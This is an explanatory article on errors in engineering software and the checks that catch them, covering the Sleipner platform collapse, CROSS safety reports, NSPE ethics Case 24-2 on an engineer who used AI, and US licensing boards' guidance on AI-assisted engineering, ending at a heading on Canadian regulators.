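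The calculated shear was wrong although the program made no arithmetical mistake. The engineers modelled the entire base at once, which the computers of the time could handle only by dividing it into large blocks. Near the tricells these blocks were also skewed. According to NAFEMS, the stresses in the middle of a block give the right average shear if the block is rectangular, but not if it is distorted. When NAFEMS tried a mesh similar to the original, the shear calculated from these stresses was off by about 48% at the point of measurement and 62% at the critical section. NAFEMS also showed that the forces at the corners of the blocks, another part of the output, give the exact shear however coarse the mesh. The correct answer was therefore probably available from the same computer run.

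The shear force was not the only error. The designers calculated the wall's shear strength with a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. Collins and colleagues found that this formula predicted failure at a depth of 120 metres, almost twice the true figure. If that prediction used the correct forces, as it appears to, the wall would have passed its check even without the error in the finite element analysis, because 120 metres is more than 105. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, but their reason was that the joint between the walls needed a separate detailed analysis, which nobody had carried out.

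The reinforcement was also poor. Stirrups, the steel ties that help concrete resist shear, stopped just below where the wall broke, and some anchoring bars across the joint were too short. Collins and colleagues calculated that either extending the stirrups upwards or lengthening those bars by half a metre would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water. The wall would then have survived that day, though its capacity would still have been well short of 105 metres.

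The designers did make manual checks. Their software analyzed several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the load was underestimated and the strength overestimated, the ends of the tricell walls were never selected. This seems to me the most instructive fact in the case, because the manual checks depended on the software's selection.

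Formal quality assurance also missed the weakness, and Statoil's team noted that the designers had made few independent evaluations of the analysis. The software had been developed for earlier platforms of the same type, so its users already had good experience with it. The NSPE panel had worried about this kind of experience in 1990.

The technical findings are well supported. Statoil's team considered 24 other possible causes. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation, and full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed it. Collins and colleagues' computer model put the failure at 62 metres, close to the actual 65.

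Collins and colleagues put the cost of the base at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* recounts that the insurers paid out 2.3 billion Norwegian kroner, and that the builder and the Aker group later paid 340 million in a settlement without admitting liability. Correcting the design software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and the builder had completed most of the structure. Gas began to flow in August 1993, in time for the original delivery date.

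### Errors in the program and errors in the model

The fault at Hartford was in the engineer's model of the frame rather than in the software. ASCE's summary of the case makes this unclear, because it mentions "inadequacies in the modeling software" and then describes a simplified model of the frame. The passages that Martin and Delatte quote from LZA concern what the engineer's model included and where it placed the loads. Even a much better program would have given much the same reassuring result for the same simplified frame.

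Sleipner is harder to classify as a human or software error. People chose the coarse mesh, and a committee wrote the strength formula. But Collins and colleagues also mention flaws in the analysis and design routines, and a routine that takes forces from unsuitable points is defective for that job even if its arithmetic is correct. Ivar (1997), in a paper for the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, recommended both more teaching of basic structural mechanics and automatic warnings in commercial software when a calculation risks being wrong.

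Engineering programs sometimes contain errors. Most of the public examples come from CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a British scheme through which professionals report safety concerns in confidence and an expert panel comments on them. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a building control officer who kept seeing the same mistake in submitted calculations in 2016. The cause was a flaw in the design software, and none of the designers had caught it before submission. In another case, published by CROSS (2026), a program's built-in database held wrong data for a steel section, so an engineer could model a building correctly and still get the wrong answer.

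A third complaint, in Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170*, was that a widely used package adds the ordinary imposed load on a roof to the snow and wind loads, which the European code does not require. Assuming extra downward load usually makes a design safer, but load on a roof also helps hold it down against wind, so a designer who counts load that may not be there will underestimate the uplift. The panel considered software faults relatively rare and errors in using software more likely.

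One such error produced a concrete floor slab with less than half the reinforcement it needed. The slab had to support masonry walls that did not line up with the walls below. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) explains that the designer saved time by modelling the masonry as thin concrete walls. The program then treated the walls as stiff beams that helped hold up the floor, although they only rested on it. The slab cracked after construction and needed substantial strengthening. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* describes a more realistic model, in which each wall is a row of columns with pinned ends. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the model.

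CROSS has published more than a thousand reports, but because people submit them voluntarily, the reports can't be used to estimate how often either kind of error occurs. The panel's view that users cause most of the problems is informed opinion, though it fits the Hartford case and most of the Sleipner case.

### The checks that professional bodies wrote down

CIRIA, a British construction research association, published *Guidelines for checking computer analysis of building structures* in 1988, three years before the Sleipner platform sank. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) later produced its own guidelines. According to ENR's *Book Stresses Stopping to Think* (2002), the institution had recognised that slow manual methods gave designers time to reconsider their models, and that fast software took this time away unless they deliberately stopped.

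The speed of computers may have removed another protection, the spare strength in structures. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who argued that designers working by hand usually settled for somewhat oversized structures because refining every part took too long. A computer makes it practical to trim each part to the minimum the design code allows, which leaves less room for a mistake anywhere else.

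The Canadian province of Ontario took a more regulatory approach. In 1999 its licensing body, Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), adopted a practice statement that required engineers either to use software that a licensed engineer had approved or to verify that the software had produced acceptable results. Allowing either option was a weakness, because an engineer with an approved program could have modelled the Hartford roof without its braces and still satisfied the statement.

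PEO's council approved a fuller guideline, *Professional Engineers Using Software-Based Engineering Tools*, in April 2011. According to *Software engineering* (2011), an article in PEO's magazine *Engineering Dimensions*, the guideline applies to commercial and free software, whoever wrote it, and covers the program's overall performance and the quality of its output. PEO still lists the guideline on its *Software/Computers* resource page.

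The guideline's main requirement is that engineers understand the principles, equations, models, algorithms and assumptions inside the tool. PEO conceded that this is "often difficult to determine, just by using a program", so an engineer has to read the documentation or get training. At Sleipner, engineers needed to know that a stress reading from the middle of a skewed block is unreliable. Nobody would learn that from the results, which looked normal.

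The CROSS panel advised designers to consider, before choosing a software package, how they will check its output. The reporter who complained about roof loads had found that the program's interface made it hard to change the load combinations manually. A slightly less capable program that displays its calculations may be the better choice.

Software verification tests, before a program is used on a job, whether it gives correct results within its stated limits. NAFEMS recommends using benchmark problems with known solutions, ideally ones that resemble the real job, because the engineer also learns from them how fine a mesh the program needs. Output checking is a separate step that examines the result of one run for wrong inputs, wrong modelling or implausible answers. Verification could have found the bad steel section in the database if someone had tested that section, but it would have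 found nothing wrong at Hartford, where only output checking could have helped.

British engineers often use slightly different terms. *What is the need for verification, validation and quality assurance* defines verification as showing that the mathematics is correct, and validation as showing that the idealisation of the physics is correct. By these definitions, the Hartford analysis may well have been verified, but nobody validated its model.

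A verification test covers only the version tested. An update can change a default value or a design rule, so the engineer has to run the benchmarks again before relying on the new version. Keeping the old version is also risky, because it may contain known errors or apply superseded rules. In a report published by CROSS (2025), a reporter feared that outdated software was producing unsafe designs.

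Checkers also need to be able to trace a result back to its inputs. *Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), IStructE's current guide, covers hand, finite element and automated calculations. Its companion on scripts, the small programs that engineers write for themselves, is the most concrete of these documents. It asks engineers to record the type of solver and the name and version of any software a script calls, and to log the values that enter and leave each key step. The checker should then test inputs that ought to work and inputs that ought to fail, such as zero, negative and absurdly large values. For example, a script that returns a plausible moment for a beam of negative length has a fault that tests with sensible lengths would not reveal.

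The guide comes with a form, IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, on which the checker confirms, among other things, that the data are complete and the results consistent with expectations. It offers several depths of checking, including a review of the overall process, spot checks on critical areas, and a detailed check of every element. Sleipner shows the danger of spot checks, which can miss an error if the checker chooses the wrong areas. A checker who relies on the program under review to identify the critical areas may repeat its mistake.

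### A beam that a hand check catches

The office building's 8-metre beam now carries half the earlier load, 10 kilonewtons per metre. It is simply supported, meaning its ends are pinned. A program reports a bending moment of 26.7 kilonewton-metres at the middle. That is a third of the result from a one-line hand check, wL²/8 = 10 × 8² / 8 = 80 kilonewton-metres.

A ratio this neat is more likely to come from a wrong assumption than a typing error. A moment of 26.7 is wL²/24, the value for a beam with fixed ends, so somebody entered the supports as fixed, and the program solved that beam correctly.

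| Quantity | Simply supported | Fixed ends |
|---|---|---|
| Moment at the middle | 80 kNm | 26.7 kNm |
| Moment at each end | 0 | 53.3 kNm |
| Force on each support | 40 kN | 40 kN |
| Sag at the middle | 5wL⁴/384EI | wL⁴/384EI |

The engineer can confirm the diagnosis by checking the ends of the beam, where the moment should be zero but the program gives 53.3. If the program also chooses the steel, it will size the beam for 53.3, and the beam will have only two-thirds of the strength it needs. If the engineer instead copies the 26.7 into a separate calculation, the beam will have only one-third of the strength it needs.

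Some hand checks would have missed this error. The force on each support is 40 kilonewtons in both columns, so an engineer who only confirmed that the supports carry the full 80 kilonewtons of load would have passed the wrong model. At Sleipner, by contrast, the end force was wrong, so comparing it with half the total load was the right check whether the ends of the wall were fixed or free. The engineer has to use judgment to pick a check that depends on the assumption in doubt.

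Software verification would not have helped either. The program would correctly return 26.7 for a benchmark with fixed ends and 80 for one with free ends, so it would pass both. The hand calculation of the moment does not check the program's steel database. To check that, the engineer must compare the chosen section with the manufacturer's published properties.

These formulas are elementary, and a comment from CROSS advises engineers to know the standard results for simply supported and fixed beams or keep them at hand. The comment concerned a report that resembles the Hartford case, in which a finite element model had produced a force that did not exist and the engineer responsible was reluctant to check. Simple calculations can also expose errors in far more complicated work. In Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame*, a reviewer's basic load calculation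 showed that an elaborate analysis of a building was wrong.

### What the checks take for granted

Software verification works only if the program behaves the same way each time. An engineer who tests a beam program on ten known cases learns something about the eleventh because the program will apply the same equations to it. If the same inputs could produce 80 today and 75 tomorrow, a passed benchmark would be much weaker evidence, and a checker could no longer reproduce the result from a log of inputs and outputs. A consistent program can still be wrong; the Sleipner analysis would have given the same 53% on every run.

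PEO's advice to learn a program's equations and assumptions is useful only if they are documented and the supplier lets users see them. Commercial packages already differ in how well they meet this condition. Some AI tools give varying answers and have no set of equations for users to look up. IStructE covers large language models in a separate companion to its *Calculation models*. An engineer can check the beam by hand without this documentation, because wL²/8 is 80 however the software got its answer, but must know that the ends are free to rotate.

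## What did the ethics board decide about an engineer who used AI?

In Case 24-2, NSPE's ethics panel considered an engineer who checked one AI draft thoroughly and hardly checked another. NSPE announced the opinion in its newsletter, *PE Matters* (September 2025). It appears to be the panel's first on an engineer who used AI to do engineering work. An earlier NSPE opinion addressed how a driverless vehicle should behave in an unavoidable crash, but that software was part of the product, not a tool the engineer used.

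### A thorough review and a cursory one

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer with several years' experience, had two jobs to finish for Client W. The first was a report on an organic compound that had begun to cause concern as a contaminant. The report had to describe the compound's manufacture, use and characteristics, and analyse groundwater data from a site Engineer A had been observing for over a year. The second was to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

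Engineer A was strong technically but less confident as a writer, and had relied on Engineer B, a mentor and supervisor, to review report drafts. Engineer B had recently retired, so Engineer A used AI for both jobs. According to NSPE, the software was open-source, and the drafting tool was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

For the report, Engineer A gave the software the client's information and used a few prompts to refine the output into a first draft. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched online to make sure the phrasing did not match existing text, and changed some of the wording. Engineer A sent the report to the client marked as a draft but sealed, without mentioning AI. For the plans, Engineer A entered the client's information into the drafting tool, which produced basic layouts and technical specifications. Engineer A gave these a cursory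 review and adjusted some elements to suit the site.

Client W found the report satisfactory but said it read as if two people had written it. The introduction was exceptionally polished, while the section on the monitoring data needed small edits for grammar and clarity. The client told Engineer A to revise the plans, which had some misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features required by local regulations.

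The remark about two authors suggests that Engineer A wrote the data analysis and the AI mostly wrote the background, although according to the stated facts the software drafted the whole report. If the work was divided that way, the AI's share was largely a summary of published facts, which is about the easiest kind of text to check against journals. The plans consisted of design choices, which no journal article could confirm, so the two jobs differed in how they could be checked as well as in the amount of checking.

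### Three conclusions

NSPE's ethics board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had not obtained permission to share the client's information or provided the necessary technical citations.

The board held that using the drafting tool to prepare the plans was "not unethical per se", but that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the document and giving it to the client.

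The panel found that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell Client W about the AI unless their contract required it. It added that ethical principles favour transparency when AI plays a substantial role, and that engineers should then consider disclosing it.

The second conclusion depends on Engineer A having sealed the plans, which the panel never stated. The panel reported a seal only on the draft report, and elsewhere called the plans "draft design documents". Perhaps it assumed that the plans were sealed too. This matters because section II.2.b of the Code concerns signatures, and the NCEES Model Rules do not require a seal on a preliminary drawing marked as not for construction. If Engineer A had sent unsealed plans, clearly marked as a first attempt, the client could still have reasonably complained about careless work, but II.2.b would have been a weak basis for the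 complaint. In its discussion, the panel wrote only that Engineer A "risked violating" the section.

### Competent, but without proper oversight

Because of the missing safety features, the panel cited Case 98-3, about the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM, as a similar situation. But it noted that the chemical engineer had no experience in the field, while Engineer A had "several years of experience" and "strong technical expertise", and so was "not incompetent". In the panel's view, Engineer A was working in a compromised manner, without Engineer B's help, and had relied on the AI's plans without proper oversight.

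Case 24-2 was therefore a dispute about control rather than competence, which was the issue in Case 98-3. The panel reused the older case's closing statement about engineering judgment, this time applying it to a qualified engineer.

Case 90-6 was the closer precedent, but NSPE's panel made surprisingly little use of it. The panel quoted the opening passage on CADD at length and noted the result, but left out the condition that the engineer must check the drawings "in some detail". A cursory review clearly fails that condition, so the panel could have decided the question about the plans briefly, without a new theory of AI.

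The panel also did not apply the quoted passage's requirement that engineers be proficient with the software. Engineer A had never used the drafting tool before. The panel listed this among the facts but judged competence only by Engineer A's knowledge of environmental engineering. Under the 1990 standard, Engineer A may have been competent in environmental engineering but not yet proficient with the tool.

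Engineer B's retirement is also a slightly odd explanation for the bad plans. According to the stated facts, Engineer B reviewed report drafts, and the report is the job that Engineer A did well. The Code doesn't require a licensed engineer to have a senior reviewer, and many engineers practise alone. The panel probably saw the loss of a mentor as a reason for Engineer A to take more care, not as a fault or an excuse.

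### Would a thorough check have saved the plans?

NSPE's panel accepted the report as under Engineer A's direction and control because Engineer A had reviewed it thoroughly, cross-checked key facts and adjusted the text, all after the software had written the draft. For the plans, the panel quoted NSPE's position statement on responsible charge, under which reviewing documents after they are prepared, without having been involved in their development, is not enough.

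The report might also violate the position statement if the statement is read literally. Before the drafts existed, Engineer A did much the same work on both jobs, mainly collecting and entering the client's information. For the report, Engineer A also went through a few rounds of prompts and had spent a year observing the site, which presumably informed the data analysis. The clear difference between the jobs was in how Engineer A checked the drafts.

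The panel left unclear whether a thorough check would have been enough for the plans. Its advice that engineers adopt "rigorous verification processes" suggests that it would, but the position statement suggests that Engineer A also needed to make or direct the design decisions. The stricter requirement is probably right for plans, because an engineer can confirm that every dimension is consistent and every required feature is present without deciding whether the layout suits the site.

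The panel also wrote that Engineer A had violated licensure law, and therefore section III.8.a of the Code, which requires engineers to obey state registration laws. It quoted the society's position statement but no statute, and it named no state. A licensing board might well reach the same result under its own rules, given how little attention Engineer A paid to the plans, but the panel did not show that any law required that result.

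### Treating the software like an intern

NSPE's panel compared AI with an engineering intern, a graduate who works under a licensed engineer. It observed that Engineer A's review of the report was much like the one an intern's draft would have received. In discussing the plans, the panel said that an engineer working with either an AI program or an intern should first set guidelines and constraints for the solution. The engineer should then consider and challenge any recommendation, make sure to understand the result, and accept it only if it meets the engineer's own standards and those of the profession.

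Suppose the local regulations required a valve to stop contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply. Engineer A could have listed the valve among the constraints before running the tool, then checked the finished plans against that list. A quick look over the drawings is much less likely to reveal a missing valve, because everything on the sheet can still be correct, whereas misaligned dimensions leave two numbers that don't match.

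Comparing AI to an intern is useful because it gives the engineer something to do before the software produces anything. It also sets a minimum for review. The panel held that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work, but did not say when it needs more. The comparison is limited because an intern, unlike AI, can learn from correction and take responsibility.

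The opinion is hard to follow where the panel writes that the engineer in responsible charge must provide a quality review based on experience, including critical discussions, mentorship and professional development, and that AI cannot replicate these. Mentorship could mean what Engineer B gave Engineer A, or what Engineer A might owe an intern, but it makes little sense as a duty towards a drafting tool. The panel most likely meant that Engineer A had used AI in place of a mentor who used to ask awkward questions about each draft, and that the AI had not provided that scrutiny.

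### Client data

Engineer A had also put Client W's information into the AI software, which raised an ethical problem that careful checking of the report did not resolve. Section II.1.c of the Code forbids engineers to reveal "facts, data, or information" without the client's prior consent, unless the law or the Code authorises it. No consent appears in the stated facts. NSPE's panel considered the upload "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain".

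That reasoning is mistaken because the open-source label describes how software is licensed, which gives an engineer almost no information about whether a client's data stays confidential. Software is open-source if its developers let anyone inspect, change and reuse the code. An engineer can download an open model and run it on an office computer with no internet connection, so the client's data never leaves the building. A closed commercial service usually sends whatever the user types to the provider's servers.

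The panel seems to have had a website in mind, since it wrote of Engineer A uploading information to an "interface". If so, its conclusion can still be defended on narrower grounds. Sending a client's groundwater data to an outside company reveals it to that company, even if nobody else sees it, and II.1.c makes no exception for disclosures to only a few people. But the panel did not establish where the software ran or who could read the data, and the answer depends on those facts. An engineer who followed the opinion literally might avoid an open model run privately and use a closed service that stores every prompt.

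Engineer A also entered the client's information into the drafting tool, but the panel raised confidentiality only in connection with the report. Nothing in the facts explains the difference, so if uploading the information for the report was a breach, uploading it for the plans was too.

### Missing sources

The lack of citations is a separate fault and was easier to fix. Engineer A had just cross-checked the text against journal articles, so he could add references to the draft in an afternoon. Client W could not undo the disclosure of its data to an outside company.

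The board relied on section III.9, which requires engineers to give credit for engineering work "to those to whom credit is due". It reasoned that the AI-written report needed to cite the pertinent technical authorities. Engineer A's search-engine queries were not enough, because they could show only whether the phrasing was original. A language model can reword another researcher's finding, and a search for the new wording will then find nothing, even though the researcher is still due credit.

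Readers of the report also need the sources for a practical reason. If the introduction states that the compound dissolves readily in water, a later engineer at the site may base a treatment design on that statement and will want to know which study measured the solubility. Section II.3.a of the Code, which the panel did not cite, requires professional reports to include "all relevant and pertinent information" and seems at least as good a basis for requiring the sources.

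NSPE's panel wrote in its discussion that the facts did not indicate any consent or citations, but its conclusion stated that Engineer A had obtained no permission and provided no citations. This change does little harm in an invented or anonymous case, where the panel is free to decide what the facts mean, but a licensing board would need evidence.

### Whether to tell the client

The panel contradicted itself on disclosure. Its third conclusion was that Engineer A had no ethical obligation to disclose using AI, but its discussion said that AI, "while not a human contributor", had fundamentally shaped both the report and the plans, "warranting disclosure under Code section III.9". That section is mandatory, as the panel had noted a few paragraphs earlier when it used it to require citations.

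Reading "warranting" as "making appropriate" would soften the conflict but not remove it. That reading would fit the rest of the opinion, where the panel observed that no universal guideline requires disclosure and that "best practices suggest" it. But under section III.9 engineers "shall" give credit, so they cannot treat the provision as optional. Either the section covers AI and Engineer A broke it, or it does not and the panel should not have cited it.

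The second answer is better supported. Under subsection III.9.a, engineers must name "the person or persons" responsible for designs and writings whenever possible. In NSPE's *Credit for Engineering Work*, the panel recalled its earlier view that credit should normally follow responsibility and accountability, and a drafting tool has neither. An engineer who seals a design has taken responsibility for all of it and, on that principle, should also get the credit. The other opinions that NSPE files under section III.9 concern disputes between people or firms over credit, patents and copyright. The panel cited Case 83-3 for the duty to acknowledge significant contributions, which that opinion itself describes as contributions "by others".

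Client W might want to know about the AI so that it can check the plans more closely, object to the use of its data or ask for a lower fee. These reasons have little to do with credit. An older opinion, Case 92-1, contains a more suitable argument. In that case, an engineer won a prize for a bridge design without crediting another engineer who had done part of it. NSPE's panel remarked that engineers who retain others because they lack the necessary expertise must tell the client, citing section II.3.a, the rule about truthful and complete reports. An engineer who uses AI to fill a gap in expertise is in a rather similar position. The argument is weaker if the engineer has the expertise and uses AI only to save time.

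Section III.3 of the Code, in the text that NSPE publishes with its index of cases, also requires engineers to avoid statements that omit "a material fact". The panel listed that section among its references for Case 24-2 but never discussed it. It did consider the general canon against deceptive acts and found no breach, because Engineer A had not misrepresented any qualifications or expertise and the AI's text contained no inaccuracies. Accuracy is a strange test of deception, since an accurate report can still mislead a client about who wrote it.

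The strongest support for the panel's conclusion is its comparison with other design software, which is a good argument for a careful engineer but does not fit Engineer A, who had not made the decisions in the plans. Engineers do not normally tell clients which program sized a beam, and clients do not expect them to. If the engineer has made the decisions and checked the result, the client is buying the engineer's judgment whichever program was used. But a client who believes that an engineer designed Engineer A's plans has been misled, and that matters more than not knowing which program was used.

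In practice, the confidentiality rule often makes it necessary to disclose the use of AI. An engineer who needs permission to send a client's data to an AI company has to explain what the data is for, which means disclosing the AI. The panel's finding that disclosure is optional can therefore apply only where no client information leaves the engineer's control or the client has already agreed. Given the panel's view of the upload, neither was true in Engineer A's case, so Engineer A needed to tell the client about the AI even though the third conclusion imposes no duty to do so.

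NSPE's panel thought disclosing the use of AI early could have prevented misunderstandings and strengthened trust. That may be true of the report, where the change in style puzzled Client W. But disclosure would not have added the missing safety features to the plans. At best, it would have prompted Client W to check more carefully for errors, when checking for them was Engineer A's job.

### A new tool or "something more"?

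The panel asked whether AI is a new tool in the engineer's toolbox "or is it something more", and called this question "key", but never answered it directly. Much of the opinion treats AI as a tool. The panel placed it among the new technologies it had long welcomed, condemned Engineer A's "misuse of the tool", and compared it with other software to explain why disclosure is optional. Elsewhere the panel treated AI more like a junior colleague, whose recommendations the engineer should challenge and whose contribution may deserve acknowledgment. The contradiction over disclosure comes from treating AI as both. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, by contrast, calls AI software a tool.

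The panel could have avoided the question of what AI is, because the engineer has the same duties under the Code whatever the answer. An engineer has more to check when a tool proposes whole layouts than when it only draws lines, whatever the tool is called.

The label might still matter for responsible charge. The panel found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge "over the AI tool and its output", which implies that an engineer can have it over work that a program prepares. But the society's definition lets an engineer leave decisions to "others", and the panel did not settle whether a program can be one of them.

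The reprint in the society's magazine, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), gives readers even less information. It turns the question into a heading. It keeps the panel's remark that the 1990 opinion looked ahead to AI, but cuts the mention of AI and the warning that CADD could become a crutch from the quotation. It also cites Case 98-3, the CD-ROM opinion, for the duty to acknowledge other people's contributions, whereas the case page cites Case 83-3. The reprint's citation is almost certainly a mistake, since the CD-ROM opinion was about competence.

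The panel does not seem to have returned to the subject in its next series of cases. NSPE's *Bridge Safety After Earthquake* and *Temporary Shelter Design* are about structural safety, and *Future Consulting Offer During QBS Consultant Selection* is about a possible conflict of interest. In *Social Media Criticism*, an engineer attacks a firm's bridge design in a video. That opinion includes a dissent, but Case 24-2 does not, so there is no sign that its mixed statements on disclosure came from a split among the members.

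### The civil engineers and Watson for Oncology

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) took a different approach to AI in an ethics column of March/April 2025, some months before NSPE announced Case 24-2. Tara Hoke, the society's general counsel, wrote the column about a medical product. IIBEC, an institute of building enclosure consultants, reprinted it as *Mishandling AI Tools Puts Engineers at Risk for Ethics Violations* (2025).

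IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. IBM reportedly spent $4 billion on health-data companies to build it, and doctors at a leading US cancer hospital trained it. Real patient records were incomplete, hard to read and scattered across incompatible systems, and treatment guidelines kept changing, so the trainers increasingly used hypothetical patients and the treatments they would have chosen for them. As a result, the system largely reflected the preferences of a handful of doctors at one hospital. Users abroad found that it recommended drugs they could not get or treatments that did not fit local protocols.

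According to IIBEC's reprint, the press later reported that IBM's system had made unsafe recommendations in internal tests. In one test, it recommended bevacizumab, which can cause fatal bleeding, for a hypothetical 65-year-old man with lung cancer and a history of severe bleeding. IBM replied that such errors were part of training and did not reflect how the product performed in practice. There was little evidence that the system improved doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes, and IBM eventually sold its health-data business.

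Hoke concluded from this that engineers have a duty to investigate an AI tool and understand its range of uses. Engineers who rely too much on one may take on work beyond their competence, serve clients badly or make careless decisions that endanger people. The column mentions privacy and the ownership of AI-created content only in passing, and does not discuss seals or whether to tell the client about AI use. It does not judge any particular engineer, so it is less useful than Case 24-2 to someone deciding whether to sign a set of plans.

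Hoke's duty to investigate is more useful to someone choosing a tool because it would have applied before Engineer A entered any data. NSPE's panel did not address Engineer A's inexperience with the drafting software. Watson's recommendations did not account for local medical practice, and Engineer A's plans similarly lacked features that local regulations required. The panel did not explain why the tool left them out, but an engineer who had asked where the tool's designs came from would at least have known to check the local rules first.

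Hoke was heartened that there were no reports of harm to patients, and credited the doctors who had weighed Watson's advice against their own judgment. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, because a patient harmed by a poor recommendation might never have learned that it came from Watson. But the column also reports that Watson mainly helped by confirming diagnoses and treatment plans that doctors had already made, which makes Hoke's explanation more plausible. Those doctors could compare Watson's answer with their own, whereas Engineer A had no independent design to compare with the tool's plans.

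## What do licensing boards and engineering societies now require?

NSPE's panel could find Engineer A's conduct unethical, but only a licensing board could take away Engineer A's licence. Since 2024, several boards and societies in the United States and Canada have published their own advice on AI. They agree that the licensee stays responsible for AI-assisted work, and most add that engineers must not use AI to work beyond their competence. They disagree about which records engineers must keep, whether they must tell the client, and how well they must understand what the tool did.

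Very little of this advice is new law. If a US board charged an engineer over the use of AI, it would most likely apply an existing rule on sealing or competence that it wrote with human assistants in mind.

### Texas and North Carolina

In November 2024, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors answered licensees' many questions about AI with a two-page letter, *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024). Despite the title, the board decided not to develop a new advisory opinion because it concluded that the state's engineering act and its own rules already dealt with AI adequately. Under the rules it cited, engineers are responsible for whatever they seal, so they should review the software's output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. They should not use AI on a project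 unless they already have the competence for it.

The Texas board's third caveat is that engineers should know how the software uses and stores the client data they enter, so that they can keep it confidential. In Case 24-2, NSPE's panel treated an upload to open-source software as much the same as publication. The Texas advice is better because an engineer has to find out where the data goes.

Engineer A's plans would also have failed the Texas test, because they lacked safety features that local regulations require and so were incomplete. But the board did not ask for any particular records or mention telling the client.

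The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors went much further in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* require engineers to keep direct control of the work, oversee every data input and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Engineers should supervise the work both during the project and at the end, and know the project well enough to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The board also expects them to keep records of all data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures.

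An engineer who runs a program overnight and carefully reads the finished drawings in the morning might satisfy the Texas caveat about reviewing outputs. That approach would be hard to defend in North Carolina, because the engineer took no part in the work before it was finished.

Some of the North Carolina guidelines are stricter than the board can have intended. They apply whether AI assists or produces the final product, and they contain no exception for trivial uses. Read literally, they require an engineer who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph to keep a record of the request. Engineers are also to give AI only data that a licensee has verified as "accurate and complete", but site data is seldom complete. A soil investigation samples the ground at a few boreholes, and engineers routinely design foundations by judging what lies between them. The board presumably wanted engineers to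 check that the data is correct and sufficient for the job, which is reasonable.

The North Carolina board's guidelines are based on its administrative code but are not a rule themselves. The board cites the code for the requirements of responsible charge and competence, and quotes it on the authority to change or reject work in progress. It cites no provision on the ability to reproduce an output. If an engineer sealed AI-generated plans without being able to reproduce them, the board would probably have a stronger case for a lack of responsible charge than for a breach of the guidelines.

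### The national councils and societies

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in New Orleans in August 2025, as NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reported. NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) records delegates from 67 of the 69 member boards at the meeting. NCEES placed the statement in its manual of policies and positions, not in the Model Law or Model Rules, so a state that has adopted the model text has not also adopted the AI statement.

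NCEES statement 6.10 is firmer about checking than the Texas letter. Licensed professionals must independently check AI output before using it, and must not use AI to practise outside their competency. The results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions. NCEES put these last points under the heading "Validation/Transparency", but the transparency concerns the work, and the statement does not require professionals to tell clients about AI.

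NCEES also wants its member boards to write specific guidelines or rules on AI. The Texas board had decided nine months earlier that it didn't need any. Both positions are defensible. The old rules do cover Engineer A's plans, and a board that writes detailed rules for today's tools will soon have to rewrite them. But an engineer who reads only a general duty to review doesn't learn what to write down or how thorough the review must be.

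Idaho's board took a cautious course between the two. In January 2026 it sent its licensees the full statement with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, 2026). The board had noticed a national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, and expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years. But it told engineers that the position statement "has not been adopted into Idaho law or rule". Ignoring the statement therefore does not itself break any Idaho law or rule, although the board could still cite it as evidence of what careful engineers do.

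The design regulators' joint statement on AI is more general still. It was approved on 14 January 2026 by the leaders of the Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR), which brings together NCEES and its counterparts for architecture, interior design and landscape architecture. According to CLARB, the landscape architecture member, the leaders affirmed that AI can support practice but cannot replace professional judgment, ethical responsibility or regulatory accountability. At the same meeting, they discussed possible joint guidance on the fraudulent or improper use of seals. That guidance could eventually matter more to engineers who use AI than the statement does. According to Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, the publications of ICOR, NSPE and two architects' bodies do not establish a single nationally binding method of verification.

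The civil engineers' society, ASCE, had taken its position earlier, in July 2024. Its *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design, construction and public safety, and that AI cannot replace the judgment of a licensed professional engineer, partly because AI cannot be held accountable. The statement seems meant for legislators who might wonder whether AI could do the engineer's job. It prescribes no checks or records, so it would be of little help to an engineer deciding how to check a drainage plan.

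Two other US statements have a narrower audience. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) covers people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety, so it offers little guidance to an engineer who only buys a drafting tool. According to Missouri S&T's *Engineering certification board adopts AI and ethics policies* (2026), the Council of Engineering and Scientific Specialty Boards adopted an AI policy in March 2026 that stresses transparency, accountability and verifiability.

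### Canada's regulators

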